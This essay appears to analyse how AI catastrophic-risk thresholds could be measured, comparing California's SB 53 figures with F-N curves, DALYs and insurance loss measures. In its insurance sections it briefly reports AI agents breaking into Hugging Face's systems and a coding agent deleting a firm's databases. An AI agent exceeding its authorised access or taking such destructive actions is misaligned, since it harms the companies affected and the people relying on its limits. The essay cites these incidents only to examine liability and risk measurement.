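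This objection is stronger against using a harm scale to justify a violation than against using one to decide which incidents a company must report. A regulator can record that a model discriminated against 30,000 people without suggesting that a large enough benefit would have made the discrimination acceptable. The EU's AI Act lists breaches of rights as incidents, and it also bans certain practices, such as building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. That ban applies however few people the database harms.

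Limited budgets make it hard to treat rights as constraints rather than weigh them against deaths. In *The Cost of Rights* (1999), Stephen Holmes and Cass Sunstein argue that every legal right costs public money to enforce, so protecting rights always involves choices about spending. If a regulator has 100 days of inspectors' time, and investigating a biological risk and a surveillance system would take 60 days each, it can't complete both. Choosing one puts it ahead of the other, even if the regulator refuses to write down an exchange rate between rights violations and deaths.

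A defender of constraints can answer that refraining from a violation is different from preventing other people's. A developer that declines to build a surveillance tool doesn't need to compare it with a pathogen, because it can refuse to build the tool and still guard against the pathogen. It does have to compare the two harms when it pays staff to stop customers from turning an ordinary model into a surveillance tool, since the same staff could be testing for biological misuse. So the argument from budgets works well for preventing misuse, but it doesn't show that a company may itself violate rights for a large enough benefit.

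Spending is also a poor guide to what people value. A company might spend ten times as much on biological safeguards as on preventing discrimination without considering a death ten times as bad as an injustice. Biological tests may be expensive, its lawyers may fear one kind of lawsuit more than another, or extra money may do little to reduce discrimination.

The number of deaths can matter even in a theory that treats rights as constraints. Nozick left open whether rights might give way to avert a catastrophe. Someone who would forbid mass surveillance if it saved 60 people but permit it if it saved a million needs a threshold somewhere in between. This differs from an exchange rate because, below the threshold, saving lives doesn't count in favour of the surveillance at all. But somebody would still have to decide how many deaths are enough.

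A legislature could avoid the conversion for elections by adding a separate trigger. California could keep its figures for people and property and also treat an influence campaign as catastrophic if it leads a court to annul a statewide result. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports described a coordinated online campaign for the leading candidate. An annulment is easy to confirm, so the trigger would not depend on proving that messages changed enough votes to matter, which is difficult. The trigger would miss undetected campaigns, and a government that controlled its courts could keep them from annulling an election it had rigged.

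## Would a curve of frequency against deaths serve better than a single number?

California's threshold of more than 50 people does not distinguish an accident expected once a century from one expected once in a million years, if the developer considers both foreseeable and material. It also puts 60 deaths in the same category as 60,000. Regulators of nuclear and chemical plants have dealt with both problems by using a graph called an F-N curve, which shows the frequency (F) of events that kill N or more people.

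### How to draw the curve

Suppose an analyst estimates that one developer's models could contribute to four kinds of fatal event:

| Event | Deaths (N) | Events per million years | Events per million years that kill N or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital software failure | 3 | 2,000 | 2,301 |
| Attack on a power grid | 20 | 200 | 301 |
| Pathogen release | 60 | 100 | 101 |
| Larger outbreak | 2,000 | 1 | 1 |

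A rate of 100 per million years means a 1 in 10,000 chance each year. The analyst fills in the last column from the bottom up. An outbreak that kills 2,000 people also counts as one that kills at least 60, so the rate for 60 or more deaths is 100 + 1 = 101. Adding the rate of 200 for grid attacks gives 301 for 20 or more deaths.

The F-N curve plots the last column against the number of deaths. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal interval multiplies the figure by ten. On ordinary axes, the 2,000-death outbreak would stretch the scale so far that the other three events would be bunched together. The curve descends to the right in steps. A regulator can draw a criterion line across the graph and treat any risk above it as intolerable. SB 53's casualty figure would be a vertical line just past 50, because it sets no frequency.

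The method comes from nuclear safety. In 1967, F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety engineer, proposed a line that limited how often a reactor could release a given amount of radioactive material. Larger releases had to be rarer. Beattie (1975) used this line when writing about where to build reactors. Later analysts put deaths on the horizontal axis instead of the amount released.

An F-N curve adds events together, which makes it harder to manipulate than a risk matrix, a grid on which companies rate each event by likelihood and severity. *Safety Standards*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, points out that a matrix generally ignores the cumulative effect of several events. A company using a matrix could split one worrying risk into ten scenarios and rate each one low, but on the curve the ten would add up to the original risk.

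### A British point and a Dutch line

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), classes an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based its criteria on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The figure therefore reflects a political decision about one place. The accounts of how California chose its own figure of 50 don't mention this criterion.

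The Dutch guideline for the frequency of N or more deaths was 10⁻³/N² a year. Staatsblad's *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (2004), the decree that set it out, gives three points on this curve: 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 or more deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more.

At 50 deaths, the British criterion is 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year and the Dutch one is 10⁻³/2,500, or 4 × 10⁻⁷. The Dutch figure is 500 times stricter, but the two criteria cover different kinds of site. The British criterion, from HSE, applies to a "single major industrial activity", which can be all of a company's chemical units at one location, a cross-country pipeline or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. The Dutch decree covers individual facilities, including filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas.

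The number of sites could account for much of the difference. TU Delft describes a method that divides a national limit among independent sites. With 1,000 sites and the method's values for industrial risk, it gives exactly the Dutch line. With ten sites, it gives a line 100 times more lenient. At 50 deaths, that line is 1 in 25,000 a year, only five times stricter than the British figure.

### What the slope means

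On logarithmic axes, the Dutch line has a slope of −2, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times rarer. HSE's criterion is a single point, but analysts often extend it with a slope of −1, which makes the limit 0.01/N a year, where N is the number of deaths. An accident that kills ten times as many people then need only be ten times rarer. Høj explains in *F-N Criterion lines* that frequency multiplied by deaths is constant along such a line. Here it is 0.01 expected deaths a year.

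This table compares the invented developer with both lines, in events per million years:

| Deaths | The developer's curve | British point extended, slope −1 | Dutch line, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 301 | 500 | 2.5 |
| 60 or more | 101 | 167 | 0.28 |
| 2,000 or more | 1 | 5 | 0.00025 |

Throughout its length, the developer's curve lies below the extended British line and above the Dutch one. It is 120 times the Dutch limit at 20 deaths and 4,000 times the limit at 2,000 deaths. Neither government intended its criterion for AI, and HSE warns that the British one may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

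TU Delft calls a slope of −1 risk neutral and a slope of −2 risk averse. The usual argument for the steeper slope is that the public minds 1,000 deaths in one explosion more than 1,000 deaths in separate car crashes. A disaster can also do further harm by overwhelming hospitals or destroying a whole town. But a steep line can direct money away from the accidents that kill the most people on average. Under the Dutch line, a 1 in 100 million yearly chance of 1,000 deaths is too high, while a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of ten deaths is just acceptable, although the expected deaths are ten times higher in the second case.

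Britain allows for aversion to large accidents when it tests whether the cost of a safety measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. According to guidance quoted in HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, that judgment should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". An operator would therefore have to spend more to prevent one 60-death accident than to prevent 60 single deaths. This is more flexible than a steep line, but each inspector has to decide how much extra weight to give large accidents.

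Neither country has used these criteria as strict limits. HSE calls its figures guidelines, and its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* described a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risks, which are a concern only because many people could die at once. The Dutch decree required officials to compare a site with the line and explain their decision. The Netherlands has since stopped requiring the calculated curve. Under its new environmental planning law, officials instead map areas where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could threaten people indoors, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020). They must still consider the chance of an accident that kills ten or more people.

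The boundaries of the new Dutch areas depend on physical effects, such as a given level of heat. These boundaries are somewhat like capability thresholds, because an official can calculate how far heat spreads without estimating how many people will die.

### From a death limit to a capability test

Koessler and colleagues list F-N diagrams, which plot frequency against deaths, as one way to display a risk threshold for AI. They found that regulators who limit deaths usually set several pairs of frequency and severity instead of one. A developer would then derive its capability thresholds from those pairs.

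Suppose the limit allows a model to add at most 1 in 10,000 a year to the frequency of biological attacks that kill 50 or more people. Suppose also that one group attempts such an attack every five years, with a 0.1% chance of success without the model. If the model raises that chance to 0.15%, it adds 0.2 attempts a year × 0.05%, or 1 in 10,000 a year. The capability threshold would be the level of help that produces this increase.

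No laboratory could measure such a small increase directly, because a trial comparing people with and without the model would need nearly 80,000 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Developers have to test parts of the task instead and estimate the rest. This difficulty supports Koessler and colleagues' view that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. They suggest, for example, that a company whose estimate exceeds the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests with outside evaluators.

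Regulators also need a basis for choosing where to draw the line. Koessler and colleagues found that most seem to have copied other industries or countries, but the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people varies across those precedents from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. An AI regulator could therefore find a precedent for almost any line. The alternative is to weigh harms against benefits, as maritime regulators have done using company revenue to measure benefits. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

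Since 2024, researchers have developed the idea further than companies have. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the wording allowed them to use model capabilities instead of risk estimates. The low scores for risk tolerance in the SaferAI evaluation suggest that few have gone further. Anterola and colleagues propose limits that include frequency, but only as part of a single figure for expected harm. For the invented developer, that figure would be 0.018 deaths a year, which doesn't show whether the deaths would occur one or two at a time or all at once.

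In their 2026 review of frontier AI risk management, Ziosi and colleagues list open problems in setting risk criteria, estimating severity and likelihood, and deciding which risks to accept. An F-N criterion depends on all three. They propose no solutions, and they think the field as a whole lacks a stable scientific consensus. They cite recent attempts to adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation to AI.

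### Can anyone estimate the frequencies?

Nobody has a record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate a rate. Nuclear engineers had a similar problem because reactors seldom melt down, so they estimated the risk by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Koessler and colleagues suggest a similar method for biological attacks, in which separate assessors estimate the chance of success at each of five steps: conceiving the attack, acquiring the agent, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. Dividing the work this way would also make it harder for a company to steer the overall estimate towards the result it wants.

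Small errors in estimating each step of an attack multiply. If each of five steps has a 25% chance of success, the whole attack has about a 0.1% chance. If assessors put each step at 35%, the result is about 0.5%, five times as high. Engineers can check a valve's estimated failure rate against thousands of valves, but attackers are few and change their methods. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them, so the evidence is also divided. Data on near misses would help, which is another reason to make developers report escapes that hurt nobody.

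These difficulties most affect the far right of the curve, where death tolls are highest. Even for an outbreak that kills 2,000 people, an estimated frequency of one in a million a year is mostly guesswork. Whether extinction should be plotted there as just a very large number of deaths is a separate question.

### Two failures that add up to a pass

Even with perfect data, a criterion line can give inconsistent results. *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) makes this objection, and *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) restates it with a worked example. One system kills ten people once every ten years, and another kills 100 people once a century. The limit for each is 1/N a year, where N is the number of deaths, so both are exactly at the limit.

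If one operator runs both systems, its limit should be twice as high, or 2/N. Accidents that kill ten or more people happen 0.11 times a year across the two systems, against a limit of 0.2, so the combined operation is at 55% of its limit even though neither system has changed. If each system had accidents 1.8 times as often, it would exceed its own limit, but the combined operation would still pass.

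This happens because the test result depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the line or rises furthest above it. For the same reason, the test can reject the safer of two options. The invented developer passes the test against the extended British line with 0.018 expected deaths a year. A plant whose only possible accident would kill 50 people once in 4,000 years fails, although it has fewer expected deaths, at 0.0125 a year.

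Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, scoring each possible accident for how bad it is and choosing the option with the lowest average score. A regulator could still give large accidents extra weight, but it would have to state how much. This is the better rule for choosing between safeguards. But it still requires frequencies, and a single average can depend almost entirely on the least certain estimate. A 1 in a million yearly chance of 100 million deaths would add 100 expected deaths a year, far more than everything else in the invented table. Readers can at least see from a curve which estimate is responsible. HSE admits the method has drawbacks but calls it helpful "in the absence of much else".

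A single point such as HSE's avoids the inconsistency in the worked example. If two activities each reach the limit for accidents that kill 50 or more, together they reach exactly twice that limit.

### Per model, per company or per society?

HSE could define an industrial activity by its site boundary, but a model has no obvious equivalent. Suppose the limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people is 1 in 10,000 a year for each model. If ten companies each offer five models, all at the limit, the combined risk is about 1 in 200 a year. If the limit applies to each company instead, the combined risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year.

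That calculation assumes the risks are independent. Attackers may be able to use any of several models, so the risks can overlap instead of adding up. Suppose an attack has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance without AI and a 1 in 1,000 chance if attackers can use either of two equally capable models. If each company's baseline includes the other's model, each can claim to add no risk, although together the models make the attack ten times as likely. Koessler and colleagues warn that such a baseline could let every company behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to. A society-wide limit would cover the full increase, but a regulator would then have to divide that limit among the companies.

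A count of deaths also needs limits on time and place. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month period would suit a company's yearly planning but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. American nuclear regulators count the risk to people within 50 miles of a plant, but an AI model can contribute to deaths anywhere.

An F-N curve also counts only deaths. HSE points out that there are no agreed weights for comparing a child's death with an elderly person's, or a death from a dreaded disease with other deaths. Analysts can put another quantity on the horizontal axis, as insurers do with dollars in loss exceedance curves, but each quantity needs its own graph. The influence campaign would not appear on a graph of either deaths or dollars.

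### Turning SB 53 into a point

To put SB 53 on an F-N graph, California's legislature would first have to replace "material" with a yearly frequency. It would also have to say whether that frequency applies to each model or to all of a developer's models together, and whether it covers the total risk or only the increase due to AI. It would need to either leave serious injuries off the graph or include them by labelling the horizontal axis "casualties", which would make comparisons with other industries harder. The $1 billion figure would need a separate graph.

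A risk might then be material if a developer's models together add at least 1 in 10,000 a year to the frequency of incidents that kill more than 50 people. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, but any stated figure would give all developers the same test. The Act's three pathways could still limit which incidents count.

A single point on the curve would still treat 60 deaths and 60,000 alike. A second point at 5,100 deaths would separate them, but the legislature would have to choose a slope. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 a year at 51 deaths, the limit at 5,100 would be 1 in a million a year with a slope of −1 and 1 in 100 million with a slope of −2. Nobody can estimate AI risks well enough to tell those two figures apart, so a single point is probably all the law could use for now.

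Rough estimates would do less harm in a disclosure law like SB 53 than in a law that banned models. A developer might estimate that its models add a risk of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, a range that includes the limit. If the law used the upper end of the range, the developer would have to treat the risk as material until it had better evidence, and so would have a reason to gather that evidence.

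## Would lost years of healthy life or insured losses serve better?

Health researchers count lost years of healthy life instead of deaths, which accounts for the victims' ages and for nonfatal injuries. Insurers measure losses in money and have standard ways of combining the size of a loss with its likelihood.

### Counting years of healthy life

A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one year of healthy life lost to early death or to disability. Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez developed the measure in the early 1990s for a study of the global burden of disease. The formula is:

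DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with disability × disability weight)

The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death.

Suppose the 60 people killed in the hypothetical pathogen release were all 35 and would have lived another 50 years. Their deaths come to 60 × 50 = 3,000 DALYs. If the release had instead left 60 people of that age with a lasting injury with a disability weight of 0.1, the total would be 60 × 50 × 0.1 = 300 DALYs. The first release is ten times worse in DALYs, but SB 53 treats the two alike if the injuries count as serious.

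The weights come from surveys. For *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012), Joshua Salomon and colleagues questioned nearly 14,000 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,000 online. Respondents read short descriptions of two imaginary people and chose the healthier one. The more often they disagreed, the closer together the researchers placed the two conditions. To let the researchers compare the conditions with death, some respondents also compared a programme that saves 1,000 people from a rapidly fatal illness with one that spares a larger number from a lifelong condition. Someone who thinks sparing 5,000 people is as good as saving 1,000 gives the condition a weight of 0.2.

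The wording of such questions can greatly change the results. Panels of health professionals set the weights in the original study and gave blindness about 0.6, while the newer surveys gave it about 0.19. Critics suspect that people asked who is "healthier" don't think of a blind person as ill. A chemical release that blinded 51 people who each had 50 years left to live would cause about 1,530 DALYs under the old weight and 480 under the new one.

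### What the measure would add, and what people object to

DALYs would help most with illness and slow harm. Suppose a pathogen makes 100,000 people severely ill for two weeks and kills nobody. At the usual weight of 0.133 for a severe infection, the outbreak causes about 510 DALYs, the same as ten deaths at age 35. Under SB 53, the number of people counted as injured could be zero or 100,000, because the law doesn't define "serious injury".

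DALYs also include mental illness. If a chatbot left 10,000 users moderately depressed for six months, at a disability weight of about 0.4, the harm would be 2,000 DALYs, two-thirds as much as the pathogen release. SB 53 would count none of this harm, just as it would not count separate suicides linked to a chatbot. Researchers would still have to show that the chatbot caused the depression, and using DALYs would not make that easier.

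The oldest objection is that DALYs discriminate by age. If the pathogen had killed 60 people aged 80, each with ten years to live, the total would be 600 DALYs instead of 3,000. A threshold of 2,500 DALYs, equal to 50 deaths at age 35, would cover the first release but not this one. Defenders reply that DALYs count every year of life equally, whoever loses it. That is true, but a law that counts deaths treats every person equally, and few legislators would want to defend a threshold that excludes the deaths of 60 nursing home residents because of their age. The original study also gave extra weight to years in young adulthood. Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson criticized this weighting in a 1997 review, and the researchers later dropped it.

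Disabled people object to DALYs for a separate reason, because saving their lives counts for less. Saving a healthy 35-year-old prevents 50 DALYs, but saving a wheelchair user of the same age, whose disability has a weight of 0.3, prevents only 35, because part of each remaining year already counts as lost. The US Affordable Care Act forbids a federally backed research institute from using a cost threshold based on any measure that discounts a life for disability. An AI law built on DALYs would draw the same objection.

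DALYs are also less practical for triggering a report than for comparing threats in advance. Within California's 15-day reporting deadline, a developer could count the dead but not estimate how long each survivor will be ill.

DALYs also don't count damage to property or rights. The invented cyberattack, with 3 deaths and $4 billion of damage, would score 150 DALYs if the victims were 35, with nothing added for the $4 billion. The influence campaign would still score zero.

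Some economists have tried to widen the measure by counting wellbeing-years. One wellbeing-year is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. British Treasury guidance from 2021 values it at £13,000. This wider measure can include harms such as mass surveillance. If surveillance lowered the satisfaction of a million people by 0.1 points for a year, the loss would be 100,000 wellbeing-years.

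The number is hard to trust, though. If the 60 people killed by the pathogen had rated their lives at 7, and a score of 0 means a life no better than death, they lost 60 × 50 × 7 = 21,000 wellbeing-years. The surveillance would then be almost five times as bad as the deaths. If a score of 2 means a life no better than death, they lost only 15,000. A life satisfaction score, like a public outrage score, could also miss surveillance that stays secret.

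### How insurers describe a risk

Insurers start from a loss exceedance curve, which gives the yearly chance that losses will reach or exceed each amount. It resembles an F-N curve with dollars in place of deaths, though insurers often plot the total for a year instead of single events. Suppose an insurer covers many companies and expects at most one of these losses in any year:

| Event | Chance per year | Loss | Chance of losing at least this much |
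|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent deletes one client's records | 10% | $10 million | 13% |
| Wave of automated fraud | 2% | $200 million | 3% |
| Widely used model fails | 0.8% | $1.5 billion | 1% |
| Major cyberattack | 0.2% | $4 billion | 0.2% |

The average annual loss is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability, or $1 million + $4 million + $12 million + $8 million = $25 million. The insurer must collect roughly this much each year to break even over the long run, before counting its other costs.

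The probable maximum loss is the amount that losses have a stated small chance of reaching. Here, it is $1.5 billion for a 1% chance, which insurers would call the 1-in-100-year loss. Tail value at risk is the average loss in the worst years. Of the worst 1% of years here, four in five have a loss of $1.5 billion and one in five has a loss of $4 billion, so the average is $2 billion.

These measures respond differently to a larger catastrophe. If the cyberattack cost $40 billion instead of $4 billion, the 1-in-100-year loss would stay at $1.5 billion, but the average annual loss would rise to $97 million and tail value at risk would rise to $9.2 billion. A probable maximum loss does not reflect the size of losses rarer than its cutoff, so a regulator worried about the worst outcomes should ask for tail value at risk.

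Insurers publish some of these figures for natural disasters. Swiss Re Institute's *Natural catastrophes in 2025* (2026) gives a 10% chance of a year with insured losses of about $320 billion, which is one point on an exceedance curve. Verisk's *Global insured catastrophe losses now expected to average $171 billion annually* gives the average annual loss in its title. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, asked its member syndicates to report their 1-in-200-year loss from non-natural catastrophes as part of planning for 2026.

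Verisk and Swiss Re can simulate thousands of storms from weather records and maps of buildings. For AI, insurers would face the same shortage of data as anyone drawing an F-N curve. The shortage would affect tail value at risk most because that measure depends on the rarest events.

### Rules that already mix people and money

Insurers themselves don't rely on money alone to decide what counts as a catastrophe. Swiss Re Institute includes an event in its annual sigma study, a long-running survey of disasters, if it reaches any one of these figures for 2025:

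| What it counts | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Insured loss, shipping | $27.4 million |
| Insured loss, aviation | $54.9 million |
| Insured loss, other | $68.1 million |
| Total economic loss | $136.3 million |
| Dead or missing | 20 |
| Injured | 50 |
| Homeless | 2,000 |

Like California's threshold, this one can be met by any one of several kinds of harm, but it covers more kinds and its figures are much lower. In 2025, 280 events met it. It counts injuries separately from deaths, and either 50 injuries or 20 deaths are enough. Dividing the economic loss threshold by the death threshold gives about $6.8 million per death, a third of the $20 million that SB 53 implies. The homelessness threshold covers disasters that ruin thousands of lives without killing or injuring anyone, which SB 53 would count only as property damage.

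American nuclear law has a closer precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 arranges insurance for nuclear accidents and limits how much plant operators pay. Congress later added a category of accident, the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", that makes it easier for victims to claim. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the statute requires both a substantial release and substantial damage for an accident to qualify. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences* sets out the criteria.

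For the release, radioactive material must escape from its intended place of confinement, or radiation must occur offsite, and the Commission must find one of the following:

- at least one person offsite was, could have been or might be exposed to a dose above 20 rems to the whole body or bone marrow, 30 to the thyroid or other organs, or 60 to the skin (a rem is a unit of radiation dose);
- material released from a plant contaminated at least 100 square metres of offsite property above set levels, or material released in transport contaminated any offsite property above them.

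Those levels are 0.35 microcuries per square metre for alpha radiation from elements heavier than uranium, 3.5 for other alpha radiation, and 4 millirads an hour for beta or gamma radiation. For releases from a plant, the levels are ten times higher on adjoining land that the indemnified company owns or leases.

For the damage, the Commission must find at least one of the following:

- within 30 days, five or more people offsite died or went to hospital, with objective clinical evidence of physical injury from the material's hazardous properties;
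- any one person has suffered or will probably suffer $2.5 million or more of offsite damage, or the total is or will probably be $5 million or more;
- 50 or more people have each suffered or will probably each suffer $5,000 or more of offsite damage, and the total is or will probably be at least $1 million.

SB 53 also has a two-part test, but the nuclear rule counts some losses that the California law probably doesn't, such as the cost of protective measures and the loss of use of a building. The nuclear rule's last test also measures how widely a loss is spread. A $2 million loss would qualify if 400 households each lost $5,000, but not if a single company lost the whole amount. A test like that would suit AI-enabled fraud, which can take modest sums from many people.

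The Commission warns in the regulation that the release levels serve only to administer the law and do not mark the point at which radiation starts to injure people. When the Commission declares an extraordinary occurrence, companies lose certain defences, such as the argument that they weren't at fault, but each victim must still prove the injury, its cause and its cost.

The dollar figures have not changed since 1968, while American consumer prices have risen about ninefold, so it now takes only about a ninth as much real damage to reach them. The requirement for both parts has also mattered in practice. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, many thousands of people left their homes and insurers paid their costs. But the highest estimated dose to anyone offsite was below 0.1 rem, and the Commission decided that the accident was not an extraordinary occurrence.

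### What insurers are doing about AI

Many American insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business liability insurance. ISO, a Verisk business that drafts standard policy wording, released three exclusions that took effect in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the broadest as removing cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a wide definition of generative AI, which covers any trained machine-learning system "with the ability to create content or responses".

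W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, went further in 2025 with an "absolute" exclusion that removes nearly any use or development of AI from policies protecting directors and professional firms. S&P Global, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG and Great American also asked regulators to let them limit AI claims. It's unclear how many insurers use such wording. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know. A policy that doesn't mention AI may cover the risk by default, which insurers call silent cover.

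Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reported in August 2026 that most cyber insurers were clarifying their policy wording instead of excluding AI. A few companies, including Munich Re and the specialist Armilla AI, sell separate policies for failures such as a model's false output. Reuters adds that insurers have few past claims on which to base prices.

The Hugging Face attack shows that insurance cover can depend on which company is claiming. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, explains that a typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access by a person or a program, so a victim like Hugging Face may well be covered. The company whose agents broke in is less likely to be covered, because its cyber policy won't automatically pay for an attack on someone else.

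Lloyd's underwriters have worried more about bad advice than about escapes. The Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026) reports 144 responses from mid-2025. Of four scenarios, respondents rated the potential impact highest for professional indemnity, in which a firm relies on an AI tool and gives a client costly wrong advice. None of SB 53's pathways covers that scenario. The survey predates the 2026 break-ins, and its scenarios did not include a pathogen or an attack on a power grid, so it is not evidence that underwriters consider those less serious.

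Lloyd's has since become more concerned about cyber risk. In a May message, Rachel Turk, Lloyd's chief of performance, said AI was making both the attacks and the extent of cover harder to predict (Wells, 2026, *Lloyd’s warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors*). Insurance Times reports that Lloyd's is reassessing the disaster scenarios it uses to test cyber insurers and replacing one of them.

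### Why insured loss understates harm

An insured loss is only the part of the damage that an insurer agreed to pay for. According to Verisk, natural catastrophes cause an average of more than $450 billion in economic losses worldwide each year, and insurers cover about 38% of that.

Insured losses leave out the most in poor countries. In Swiss Re Institute's figures for 2025, Asia had 71% of the people who died or went missing in catastrophes but 7.5% of the insured losses. North America had 3% of the victims and 80% of the insured losses. A developer that ranked threats by insured loss would put a fire in Los Angeles far above an earthquake in Myanmar.

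Even in a rich country, the pathogen release might add little to insured losses. Swiss Re Institute's figures exclude life insurance and liability, so they would omit both life insurance payments to the 60 families and the families' lawsuits. The institute acknowledges that omitting liability understates the cost of man-made disasters.

Insurance covers only a small share of cybercrime losses worldwide. Reuters' *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows* cites a forecast of $16.6 billion in cyber premiums worldwide for 2026. Even if insurers paid out every dollar of premium, they would cover only about 3% of the yearly cost of cybercrime by Anterola and colleagues' central estimate, or 17% by their low estimate.

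Policy limits reduce insured losses further. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion article, warns that a company with $5 million of cyber cover may find that only $500,000 applies to AI. It also describes a coding agent that deleted the databases of a firm called PocketOS in April 2026. The agent had valid credentials, so a policy written for break-ins might have paid nothing.

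Some AI losses are also counted under other types of claim. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) summarises a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial, which was tracking AI-related cases that could cost the industry about $100 million. AI would not rank among Allianz's 20 largest causes of claims, although businesses placed it second in the insurer's 2026 survey of risks. Allianz attributes part of this gap to losses that companies record as cyber, product liability or crime. The classification problem is real, though Allianz sells insurance and so has a reason to stress hidden dangers.

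### When every client fails at once

Insurance depends on pooling, which works only if most clients don't suffer losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. The number of claims will almost always fall between 70 and 130, so an insurer with $130 million available each year is fairly safe.

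Now suppose all 10,000 clients rely on the same AI model, which fails once a century, costing each of them $1 million. The average annual loss is still $100 million, but it now comes from one year with $10 billion of claims and 99 years with none. At $130 million a year, the insurer would need 77 years of premiums to cover those claims. Tail value at risk, over the worst 1% of years, rises from about $127 million to $10 billion. Adding clients makes independent losses more predictable, but here it only increases the claims in the year the model fails.

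Real clients will fall between these extremes, since some use other models or can work without one. Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, reports that a reinsurance broker warned that flaws in a popular model could cause losses across industries and countries at once. Infosecurity Magazine cites an executive at the broker Aon who said insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error.

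Insurers can protect themselves by excluding such events. Some already do, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and Reuters found others discussing it. Stewarts notes that cyber policies now also widely exclude state-sponsored attacks. These exclusions are sensible for insurers, but they make insured loss a misleading measure of danger, because the recorded loss could fall to zero for the events that do the most damage. A regulator borrowing insurers' methods would do better to draw the exceedance curve for total economic loss, whoever bears it, and keep a separate curve for deaths.

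## How does the unit change which risks are tested first?

Suppose a developer's safety team thinks its newest model creates three risks over the next year. All the figures here are invented. There is a 0.1% chance of a biological attack that kills 100,000 people, and a 50% chance of a cyberattack that does $3 billion of property damage and kills 2. Covert influence campaigns are almost certain but would cause no deaths or property loss. Suppose also that both attacks follow pathways listed in California's SB 53. The team can rank the risks in at least four ways:

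| Ranking by | Biological | Cyber | Persuasion | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chance of exceeding California's figures | 0.1% | 50% | 0% | cyber, 500 times as high |
| expected deaths a year | 100 | 1 | 0 | biological, 100 times as high |
| expected yearly loss at $14.2 million a death | $1.42 billion | $1.51 billion | $0 | cyber, by 7% |
| worst case | 100,000 deaths | 2 deaths, $3 billion | nothing counted | biological |

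If the team divided 100 days of testing in proportion to these figures, the first ranking would give more than 99 days to cyber, the second would give 99 days to biology, and the third would split the time almost evenly.

The third ranking uses the US Transportation Department's value of a statistical life (VSL), and a slightly higher value would reverse it. The two risks are equal at about $15.2 million per death. At the $20 million per person that SB 53 implies, the biological risk is larger, at $2 billion compared with $1.52 billion.

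The rankings differ in more than their unit. The first doesn't account for how far an attack exceeds the threshold, and the fourth doesn't account for how likely the attack is. Persuasion still comes last in all four rankings.

### Cyber harm in dollars

Anterola and colleagues attempted a real version of this calculation in July 2026. They used their formula for expected harm (attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success) to estimate how much expected harm AI adds, measuring cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties.

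They divide the estimated $500 billion yearly cost of cybercrime among ten types of attack. Phishing, for example, gets 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and a $10,000 loss per success, or $80 billion in total. They then estimate how much harm Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, would add if it were open to the public online. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, they assume that the model adds 10% to the existing 50,000 attempts a year, that 60% of the new attempts succeed, and that each success costs $4 million:

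5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The 60% comes from tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten runs. Across all ten types of attack, the added harm is $67.9 billion a year. Publishing the model's weights would double that figure. Safety filters would cut it to $39.3 billion, and limiting access to vetted customers would cut it to about $320 million.

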